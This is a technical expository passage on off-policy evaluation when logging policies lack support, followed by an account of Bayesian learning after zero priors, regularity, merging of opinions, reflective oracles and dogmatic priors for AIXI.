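More generally, Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the learner's loss can be as large as the range of rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidate policies. The printed proof makes the unsupported actions the best ones, which works if rewards are never negative, but they have to be the worst ones if rewards are never positive, as in the example. Capping large weights, which practitioners often do to make estimates more stable, doesn't help here because an action that never occurs in the records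 has no weight to cap.

### Deterministic targets and continuous actions

With a finite list of actions, the target policy can be deterministic, like "always the tunnel" in the first example. Its importance weight is 1/π₀ for the action it would take and zero for the others. The logging policy, however, must be random. If it is deterministic, the support divergence is the probability that the target policy takes a different action, so the log fully supports only the logging policy itself.

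A deterministic target policy is also a problem when actions are continuous. Suppose the van leaves at a random time between 6:30 and 7:30, and someone wants to know how it would do if it always left at 7:00. Almost surely no recorded departure was at exactly 7:00, because any single instant has probability zero under the logging policy. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies*, point out that the density ratio, which serves as the importance weight for continuous actions, does not exist when the target policy is deterministic.

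They fix this by accepting actions close to the target's. If departure times are uniform over the hour, an analyst could use the tenth of mornings when the van left within three minutes of 7:00 and give each a weight of 10. A wider window adds bias because it includes departures further from 7:00, while a narrower one adds variance because it contains fewer mornings. With the best window, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/5), where n is the number of records, compared with n^(−1) for a stochastic target. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as many records instead of 10.

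This method assumes that the average reward and the logging density vary smoothly with the action, and that the density near the target action is not too small. These assumptions replace the requirement that the target action itself have positive probability. If the agent makes H decisions in a row and the analyst needs a close match at each one, the rate falls to n^(−4/(H+4)), so with 16 steps a tenfold improvement would take 100,000 times as many records. Kallus and Uehara keep the n^(−4/5) rate by weighting records according to how often each policy reaches a given state, rather than by the whole history of actions.

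### Small probabilities and large variances

An action that the logging policy rarely takes causes variance instead of bias. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes with probability 0.01, and the action always earns a reward of 1. Each record contributes 1/0.01 = 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1, which is correct, but the variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99 per observation.

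For any probability p the variance is 1/p − 1, so a logging policy that tosses a fair coin would give a variance of 1. A standard error of 0.1 would require 100 records from the fair-coin policy but 9,900 from the policy with p = 0.01. With only 100 records from the policy with p = 0.01, there is a 37 per cent chance that the action never appears, which makes the estimate 0.

As p approaches zero, the variance grows without limit while the bias stays at zero. At p = 0 the estimate is always 0, so its variance is zero and its bias is −1. An analyst who looks only at the standard error could therefore mistake this useless estimate for a very precise one.

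The average importance weight is a better warning sign. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value plus the support divergence equals 1. In the deterministic van log, the policy "always the tunnel" has weight 1 on the 40 per cent of mornings with heavy traffic and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.4, which correctly implies a divergence of 0.6. This check needs only the logged probabilities of the actions taken. In a small sample, though, an average below 1 may also be due to chance.

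### Restricting actions or policies

The most direct repair is to forbid unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues set the probabilities of these actions to zero in every candidate policy and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This removes the bias, but a policy can then never choose an unsupported action, even if it is the best one. The method therefore replaces full support with the assumption that good actions are among those in the log. If the log is deterministic, only one action is left in each situation, so every candidate becomes the logging policy.

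A looser option is to allow only policies whose support divergence is below some limit κ. The learner can enforce the limit by keeping the average importance weight close to 1. In practice this amounts to adding a constant to every reward before weighting, which also deals with the problem of where zero lies on the reward scale. The method assumes that some good policy mostly chooses actions found in the log, and κ limits how much the other actions can affect the result.

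Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on credit-card fraud data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, the action was to pick a label, and the reward depended on whether it was right. They set every probability below 0.01 to zero so that the logging policies lacked full support. Restricting actions performed poorly, and the researchers suspect that it often removed the best action. Restricting policies was among the best methods on both datasets. When the rewards were shifted from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, ordinary inverse propensity weighting performed much worse, but restricting policies still worked well.

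Policy restriction labelled 88.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when 43 per cent of actions were unsupported, and 84.7 per cent when 81 per cent were unsupported. (The paper's table calls these figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the highest figures belong to a method tuned with full knowledge of the labels.) The logging policies were still partly random, so the results don't show that the method would work on a fully deterministic log.

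### Extrapolating rewards

Another approach is to fit a model to the recorded rewards and use it to predict the rewards of unsupported actions. The bias is then the model's average error on those actions, weighted by how often the target policy would take them. If a model of the van predicts that the tunnel is equally reliable in light and heavy traffic, the estimate for "always the tunnel" rises from 0.28 to 0.70. This is much closer to the true value of 0.76, but only because the tunnel's reliability is about the same in both conditions.

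Doubly robust estimators start from a model's predictions and correct them with the weighted records. If the logging policy has full support and the logged probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. Unsupported actions have no records, so the model's predictions for them are left uncorrected. Anyone who relies on the estimate without full support must instead assume that the model is right where it has no data.

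In the experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, the doubly robust method did about as well as policy restriction when the model was good. When they made the model worse by hiding some of the input features from it, every method that relied on the model did substantially worse. Policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no model.

### Pessimism and coverage

A cautious analyst can instead give every unsupported action the lowest possible reward, which Sachdeva and colleagues call conservative extrapolation. This is a simple form of pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower bound on their value rather than a best estimate.

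Pessimism greatly reduces the amount of support that a learner needs. Let L(π) be a lower bound on the true value V(π), let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and let π* be any good policy. Then:

1. V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)
2. V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*)

Line 1 holds because L is a lower bound and π̂ maximises it. Line 2 shows that the learner's loss compared with π* is at most the gap between the value of π* and the lower bound on that value. If the log covers π* well, the gap is small and the learner does nearly as well as π*, however little information the log contains about other policies. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value has no such guarantee, because a single badly overestimated policy can lead it to choose wrongly.

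This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed log how to make a series of decisions. The importance weight for a whole series is the product of the weights at each step. If a logging policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one series in a million matches a given deterministic policy throughout. Methods that estimate long-run values step by step avoid these products, but an error about an action that never occurred can spread to the values of all the states that lead to it. Pessimism limits this damage and replaces full support with single-policy coverage, which requires the log to contain the states and actions that one good policy would go through.

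Sachdeva and colleagues object that nobody can test whether a log covers an optimal policy. The guarantee in line 2 doesn't require such a test, since it applies to whichever good policies the log covers. But if the log is deterministic and the analyst has no other information, it may cover only the logging policy. The lower bounds for the four van policies are 0.82, 0.54, 0.28 and 0, so a pessimist keeps the current program. That happens to be right, but the pessimist would also keep it if the tunnel were always on time in light traffic, because any change replaces a known reward with the lowest possible one in the lower bound. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise notes that pessimistic techniques are not meant to solve fully deterministic logging.

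### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

To learn about actions that a deterministic policy didn't take, an analyst needs another source of variation, such as the boundary where the policy switches actions. Suppose the program sends the van through the tunnel when a camera counts 50 or more cars a minute. Mornings with 49 and 51 cars a minute are nearly alike except for the van's route, so comparing them shows the effect of the route at the cutoff.

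*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several actions and many background variables. It replaces the propensity with an approximate propensity score, the average probability of an action over a small neighbourhood of the situation. Under a deterministic policy, each action's score is still 0 or 1 far from a boundary, but on a smooth boundary between two actions both have a score of 1/2, so the analyst can compare records close to the boundary.

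This comparison assumes that average rewards change continuously across the boundary. To judge policies that differ from the logged one away from the boundary, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every situation. That assumption is false in the van example, because the tunnel is 0.1 worse than the bridge in light traffic and 0.4 better in heavy traffic.

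The assumption is also hard to reconcile with having such a policy, because a constant difference would make the same action best everywhere, leaving no reason to switch. If average rewards are continuous, both actions are equally good at the ideal switching point, so the measured difference for a policy that switches there would be zero, however much the actions differed elsewhere. Unless the difference is assumed to be constant, the method estimates only the effect at the cutoff, which is enough to judge a small shift of the cutoff.

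In a simulation with 50,000 records, five actions and a deterministic logging policy, the new method's root mean squared error was between 0.055 and 0.058, compared with 0.342 for a regression. The simulation's design favoured the new method because the simulated differences were constant and the regression used the wrong functional form for the background variables.

Narita and colleagues also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to the 80 per cent of targeted new customers for whom a model predicted the largest effect. A simple comparison suggested that the coupon reduced spending by 17 per cent of the average. Near the cutoff, the estimated effect was an increase of between 35 and 92 per cent, depending on the width of the band. Each extra dollar of coupon cost brought in an estimated 80 to 134 dollars of purchases. Mercari keeps a tenth of each sale,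 so it needed only 10 dollars to break even. The estimate from the narrowest band was very uncertain, at 80 with a standard error of 130, while the widest band gave 92 with a standard error of 28. The evidence supports offering the coupon to slightly more customers, but is much less informative about offering it to everyone.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, replace the assumption of constant differences with a weaker one. They prove that the average effect over the whole population is identified if each action's expected outcome is a polynomial function of the background variables. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so an action's expected outcomes on one side of the cutoff determine its expected outcomes on the other.

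The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a polynomial. The functions x² and x|x| are equal for every positive x and have opposite signs for every negative x, so data from positive x alone cannot distinguish them. The assumption rules out x|x| only because it is not a polynomial. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot test such assumptions. Their general condition is that any two models that fit the observed data equally well must give the same average outcome. They describe this condition in the published abstract as sufficient and "nearly necessary" for identification.

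### Using the randomness of clicks

Even if a website always shows the same list in the same order, its users don't always click on the same item. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses this randomness in clicks in place of randomness in the policy. Its toy example has three items, which can appear in six orders. The logging policy always shows item 1, then item 2, then item 3. The new policy shows that order with probability 0.1 and other orders the rest of the time, so the ordinary importance weight is 0.1 for the logged order and undefined for the others.

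The new method weights each item by the probability that a user clicks on it under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click probability, new policy | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Click probability, logging policy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 0.6875 | 0.78 | 2.4 |

Suppose clicks on items 1, 2 and 3 lead to average sales of 1, 2 and 3 dollars. The logging policy earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.40 dollars per visit. Applying the click weights gives 0.55 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.48 × 3 = 2.77 dollars, the correct value of the new policy. Ordinary weighting would give 0.1 × 2.40 = 0.24 dollars.

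Tanaka and colleagues replace full support with two conditions. First, if users might click on an item under the new policy, they must sometimes click on it under the logging policy. Second, the average reward after a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on the other items in the list. The second condition fails if, for example, shoppers are less likely to buy after seeing a cheaper alternative.

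The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the click probabilities. In the toy example, item 3 never appears in first place in the log, so there is no direct evidence of how often users would click on it there. A model has to infer this from other users, who may have seen item 3 at the top. The method therefore still relies on extrapolation, but of clicks instead of sales. Tanaka and colleagues show that the bias depends on errors in the ratio of the two click probabilities, so errors that affect both in the same proportion cancel out.

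In their simulations, a neural network estimated the click probabilities from 1,000 records, and the method did almost as well as with the true probabilities and had much less bias than the standard estimators. They also tested how often each estimator showed that the new policy was better than the logging policy, and the standard ones never did under fully deterministic logging. Another test used real viewing data from the video app Kuaishou but simulated the clicks. With both policies deterministic, the new method still had the lowest error but was noticeably biased. There were ten videos and only six places in the list, so the new policy could show videos that users had no chance to click on under the logging policy.

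### Variation from other times and places

Changes in the situation can also supply variation if the log contains earlier observations. Suppose the program responds to the traffic at 7:00 and the log also records the traffic at 6:00. When traffic is light at 6:00, it is sometimes heavy by 7:00, and then the van takes the tunnel. Both routes therefore have positive probability given only the traffic at 6:00. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) builds importance weights from these probabilities and combines them with a reward model.

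This requires support given the earlier situation, plus a condition called residual invariance. For each route and each level of traffic at 6:00, the model's error must be the same whatever the traffic at 7:00. The model may be wrong about the tunnel's overall reliability, as long as it is right about the difference in reliability between light and heavy traffic. The van's log contains no tunnel trips in light traffic, so this difference must come from the model's assumptions.

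In Tamano's main simulations, the standard methods' error rose sharply as the share of unsupported cases grew, while the new method's error stayed near zero over most of the range. On records from intensive-care patients, all four methods estimated the target policy's value at about 0.95. The true value was unknown, so the test could not show which method was best.

Sometimes the operator has changed the policy over time. If the van always used the bridge for 50 mornings and the tunnel for the next 50, an analyst can treat the whole log as coming from one policy that picks each route with probability 1/2. Narita and colleagues describe this approach, which cannot help when the logging policy is fixed. It also assumes that nothing else relevant, such as the season or roadworks, changed between the two periods.

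*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* uses data from other domains to cover the missing actions. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the method combines logs from several domains, such as different countries or hospitals, to make up for the lack of randomness in one of them. For the van, this could mean using records from another shop whose van takes the tunnel in light traffic. Some feature of the rewards has to carry over between domains, and Tanaka and colleagues point out that such data are rarely available.

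## Can a Bayesian recover after giving the truth probability zero?

A Bayesian learner can fail even with unlimited data if its prior gave the truth probability zero. Bayes' rule can't raise that probability above zero on any evidence the learner considered possible, so the learner needs either new hypotheses or a different update rule to recover.

### Why a zero prior stays zero

Let H be a hypothesis with probability zero and E a piece of evidence with positive probability.

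1. P(H and E) ≤ P(H) = 0
2. P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

Line 1 holds because two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. The posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, so the same two lines apply however much evidence comes in. A hypothesis with probability one also keeps that probability, because its negation has probability zero.

Evidence can overcome a small positive prior, but not a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A prior of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999. Six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, multiply these odds by a million and make them almost exactly even. Three more make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the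 prior odds are zero, they stay zero after any number of these observations.

This is why Cromwell's rule reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If you gave it zero, your probability would stay at zero even after an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

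A zero can also arise during learning. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one at random and tosses three heads. An observer who started with a probability of 1/3 for the two-headed coin now gives it 80 per cent, and after ten heads would give it 99.8 per cent. A single tail would then reduce this to zero, unless the observer had allowed for misreadings from the start. The zero is correct if the coin really landed tails, but if the observer misread it, no later run of heads can undo the mistake.

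### When no hypothesis is true

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if a learner has ruled out the truth but some of its other hypotheses remain possible, then under fairly general conditions its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the truth. Distance here means the KL divergence of the true distribution from the hypothesis.

Suppose the tunnel gets the van there on time with probability 0.9, independently each morning, but the engineer considers only two possible rates, 0.75 and 0.99. Numerically, 0.99 is closer to the true rate, but its KL divergence from the truth is larger (0.144, against 0.072 for 0.75) because late arrivals are ten times as common as 0.99 implies. If the van takes the tunnel on 100 mornings and is on time on 90 of them, the likelihood ratio favours 0.75 by about 1,340 to 1. Starting from even odds, the engineer becomes almost certain of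 a false hypothesis, and more data will strengthen that belief.

Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the error, but comparing the data with the results expected under the assumed rate can. If the true rate were 0.75, the van should be on time about 75 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The observed 90 is 3.5 standard deviations above that.

The posterior may never settle if two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner thinks it lands heads either a quarter or three-quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of three-quarters by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds never settle. The learner will at times be nearly certain of one hypothesis and at other times nearly certain of the other.

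The update is undefined if every remaining hypothesis gave probability zero to what happened. Suppose the engineer thinks that trips through the tunnel are either always on time or always late. One punctual trip rules out "always late", and a late trip the next day has probability zero under "always on time", so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. This failure is easy to notice, whereas the engineer who settled on 0.75 gets an answer that looks normal.

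### The dispute over regularity

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires regularity, the demand that every possibility have positive probability. A learner with a countable list of hypotheses can meet it, for example with priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities, no assignment of real-valued probabilities can meet it. At most ten of them can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability.

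In 1980 David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. They relied on the hyperreals, a number system from the 1960s that includes infinitesimals and otherwise behaves much like the real numbers. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) shows how to construct these probabilities. The construction takes an event's probability in each finite sample of outcomes and combines the results using an ultrafilter, a rule for which collections of samples count as large. Every outcome gets a positive probability if, for each outcome, the samples containing it count as a large collection.

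Timothy Williamson objected in 2007 with an argument about a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so x = y/2. But both events are endless runs of heads, one toss per second, and differ only in when they start. Williamson concludes that they must be equally probable, so x = x/2. The only solution is x = 0, in the hyperreals as well as the real numbers.

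Williamson makes the two events equally probable because he takes them to be isomorphic. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, disputes that premise. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, argue that it comes from a choice of mathematical model. If the number of tosses is an infinite hyperreal N, removing the first toss leaves N − 1. The two probabilities are then 2^(−N) and 2^(−(N−1)), and the second can be twice the first without contradiction. Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge that this model does not fit Williamson's description of the tosses, but they see no physical reason to prefer his description for a very large number of tosses.

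Infinitesimals also conflict with symmetry. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) considers a point x on a circle, together with every point reached by repeatedly rotating x by the same irrational number of degrees. Rotating this set by that angle removes x and adds nothing. If rotation preserves probability, x must have probability zero, which violates regularity. A defender of regularity therefore has to give up some symmetries.

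Easwaran and Hájek object that the choice of a particular hyperreal system is arbitrary. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, adds that hyperreals make finer distinctions than anyone's degrees of belief. He also shows that they do little to solve the problem of stubbornness, which was one of the main reasons for wanting regularity. If a hypothesis has an infinitesimal prior, evidence with an ordinary positive probability leaves its posterior infinitesimal. Six observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, multiply the odds by a million, but the odds remain infinitesimal. Lindley could therefore formally satisfy Cromwell's rule by giving the green cheese hypothesis an infinitesimal prior, and the astronauts' evidence would still not persuade him.

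Easwaran's own solution is to keep the zeros and treat conditional probability as basic, so that learning one proposition that had probability zero can make another such proposition probable. He argues that the charge of stubbornness then fails. If propositions with probability zero can be evidence, a learner can recover by learning one, and if they can't, he sees nothing unreasonable in never coming to believe them.

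For a continuous quantity, statisticians usually need a weaker condition than regularity. Suppose the engineer spreads the prior evenly over all on-time rates between 0 and 1. Each exact rate, including 0.9, has probability zero, but every interval around 0.9 has positive probability. After 90 punctual trips out of 100, the engineer's forecast for the next trip is 91/102, or 0.892, and with more data it converges to 0.9. The zero is harmless here because rates close to 0.9 give nearly the same predictions as 0.9 itself.

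### When forecasters come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for a much stronger kind of agreement. Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and P the learner's. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with Q-probability one:

sup over E of |P(E | history) − Q(E | history)| → 0

Here E ranges over all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future, and sup means the largest difference (strictly, the least upper bound). The learner's forecasts therefore merge with the true probabilities for all events at once. If Q is instead another person's distribution, the theorem describes how two people's opinions converge.

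A learner whose prior gives the true hypothesis weight w > 0 always meets the condition. Its overall distribution P is a mixture that gives every event at least w times its probability under the true distribution Q, so any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Taking logarithms shows that, over any number of observations, the true hypothesis's total logarithmic score can exceed the learner's by at most log(1/w). This bound has the same form as the earlier one on KL divergence, so a prior of one in a million again gives about 13.8.

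*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. If it fails, there are events with arbitrarily small probability under P but probability above some fixed α > 0 under Q. Suppose P still merged with Q. By some date, the two would almost agree after nearly every history. With two possible observations at each step, there are only finitely many histories up to that date, so an event with a small enough probability under P would also be improbable under P after each of them. It would then be improbable under Q too, which contradicts its probability under Q being above α.

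The engineer with the even prior shows how demanding this standard is. The true probability that the van is on time on exactly 90 per cent of tunnel trips in the long run is one, but the engineer gives this event probability zero, and no finite number of trips changes either value. The engineer's opinions therefore never merge with the truth in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins, although forecasts for tomorrow's trip become arbitrarily accurate. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls absolute continuity restrictive in general, but natural and perhaps unavoidable on a Bayesian reading of the theorem.

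### Mixtures over all programs

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, includes every hypothesis that a computer could calculate, to avoid excluding the truth. Each hypothesis gets a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe therefore has a prior of about one in a million. The simplest hypotheses get the highest priors, and the priors add up to at most one.

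The resulting predictor is not computable. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can list exactly the computable probability distributions. Solomonoff's class therefore also includes defective distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. A computer can approximate the mixture's forecasts ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close its approximation is.

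A predictor tends to fall outside the class it predicts. Suppose a program forecasts the next bit of a sequence. A second program can run the first and always output whichever bit the first gives the lower probability. The second program is computable if the first is, so no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. Giving the predictor more computing power doesn't remove the problem, because the same construction then applies to sequences that need that extra power.

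### Agents that predict each other

This gap matters most when the environment contains other agents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each plays a best response to its beliefs and gives positive prior probability to the others' actual strategies. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players' strategies depend on their beliefs about one another, so it is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

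*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example uses the class of strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", with one strategy for each t, including never. Against an opponent from this class, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. That plan is also in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best response is no longer in the class, because it may now be worth offering to cooperate again after a defection.

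Matching pennies shows why determinism makes the problem hard. Two players each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic, predict each other correctly and respond as well as they can. Then the sides must match, because the first player wants a match, and must also differ, because the second wants to avoid one. This is impossible, so at least one player must predict wrongly or respond badly. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither finishes.

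Randomising solves the problem in principle. If both players show heads at random half the time, each can predict the other's probabilities correctly, and neither can do better. But a player who expects the other to do this is indifferent between heads and tails, so always showing heads would be just as good. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this indifference to prove an impossibility result. They perturbed the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. Exact indifference then has probability zero, so rational players almost never randomise and cannot learn to predict each other.

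### Reflective oracles

An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a kind that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the same oracle. A query names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always finish, the rules are:

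- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if it is less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were more than 1/2, the program would output 1 with probability less than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, which contradicts q being more than 1/2. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2. For programs that may never finish, the oracle's answers determine how the missing probability is allocated, so every program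 has a proper distribution.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. To choose between heads and tails, a player calculates the value of each and asks the oracle which is higher. The player takes the option with the higher value, or follows the oracle's random answer if the values are equal. A deterministic best response always exists, but typically no program with access to the oracle can compute it. The solution therefore gives up determinism, but only where the player is indifferent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which describes a different kind of universal agent, also calls random tie-breaking essential for using reflective oracles.

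Foster and Young's argument does not apply to this class because it requires perturbing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, and the class contains only countably many strategies and games. The oracle can also complete unfinished programs in a way that makes the two values in matching pennies exactly equal.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2016 paper, with which it shares two authors, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It defines a grain of truth as requiring that the player's true environment, including the other players, be absolutely continuous with respect to the player's beliefs, and that the class of strategies contain a best response to those beliefs. It proves that both conditions hold for the strategies computable with a reflective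 oracle. In a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players therefore come to play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has got there. All players must also use the same oracle, because each oracle selects one of many consistent sets of mutual predictions. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The result shows that mutual Bayesian prediction is logically possible, but not how separately built agents would arrive at the same oracle.

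*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent's hypotheses describe universes that contain the agent, so the grain of truth has to cover the agent itself.

### When positive probability is not enough

Even an agent that gives every computable environment positive probability may never learn what it needs to know. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

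They prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy π, such as "always the bridge", and any small positive number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture over all computable environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It still gives every computable environment positive probability, because ξ does.

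Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05, and the van's program assigns the bridge an expected average reward of 0.6.

1. While the van uses the bridge, ν and ξ predict the same observations. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.952 and 0.048.
2. If the van took the tunnel, its expected reward would be zero under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most 0.048 overall.
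3. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.048, the program takes the bridge again, and the next morning is the same.

The program keeps taking the bridge as long as it expects an average reward above 0.05 from it. It never takes the tunnel, so it never finds out that nothing terrible would happen. Cromwell's rule doesn't prevent this, because the program gave the true environment positive probability all along. The result is also consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, since the program's forecasts about the bridge may be excellent. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't.

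The choice of universal prior matters much less for pure prediction than for an agent that chooses its own data. In prediction, switching universal priors changes the number of errors on a deterministic computable sequence only by a constant. The agent has no such guarantee, because Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well or as badly as that policy.

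Dogmatic priors also undermine the results on games. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds but could win all of them by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. With suitable dogmatic priors, both players repeat these patterns for ever, even though both priors contain a grain of truth. This can't happen in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, because players there know their own payoffs and can work out what another move would have earned.

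Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Hypotheses under which the tunnel is safe have positive probability, so the agent eventually tries it. If all players do this over the class built with a reflective oracle, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an almost-best response converges to one, even if they don't know the game. Randomness seems hard to avoid. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to get and stay within ε of the best achievable value in every computable environment. But exploration can also lead an agent into a real trap that a dogmatic prior would have kept it away from.

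### Adding hypotheses later

People often respond to a bad fit by thinking of a new hypothesis. The engineer who considered only 0.75 and 0.99 might notice the 90 punctual trips, add a rate of 0.9 with a prior of one in a thousand, and recalculate from the first morning. The two old rates share the rest of the prior equally, so the prior odds of 0.9 against 0.75 are about 1 to 500. The data are about 1,400 times as probable under 0.9 as under 0.75, so the posterior odds are about 2.8 to 1 in favour of 0.9.

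Bayes' rule doesn't justify this step, because it never raises a hypothesis's probability from zero. Skyrms accepted that some changes of belief may need rules other than Bayes' rule. The engineer also used the same data to think of the hypothesis and to test it, which favours hypotheses that fit those data by chance. Giving late additions a low prior, or testing them on new data, reduces this bias. Solomonoff's mixture avoids the problem by giving every computable hypothesis a positive prior in advance, but the mixture itself is uncomputable.

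### Jeffrey updating

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain. If an experience changes the probability of B without making it certain, the new probability of A is:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B) × P_new(B) + P_old(A | not B) × P_new(not B)

Jeffrey's rule helps to prevent zeros. Suppose the observer who gives the two-headed coin a probability of 80 per cent after three heads sees the next toss in poor light, and is 95 per cent sure it was a tail. A tail would reduce the probability to zero, and a head would raise it to 89 per cent. The rule weights these two results by how likely the observer thinks each toss was, which gives 0 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 4 per cent. Later heads can raise this again.

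Jeffrey's rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that already has probability zero. If P_old(A) is zero and P_old(B) is strictly between zero and one, then P_old(A | B) and P_old(A | not B) are both zero, so P_new(A) is zero too. If P_old(B) is zero, P_old(A | B) is undefined, and Easwaran points out that the rule then fails in the same way as ordinary updating.

### Sets of beliefs

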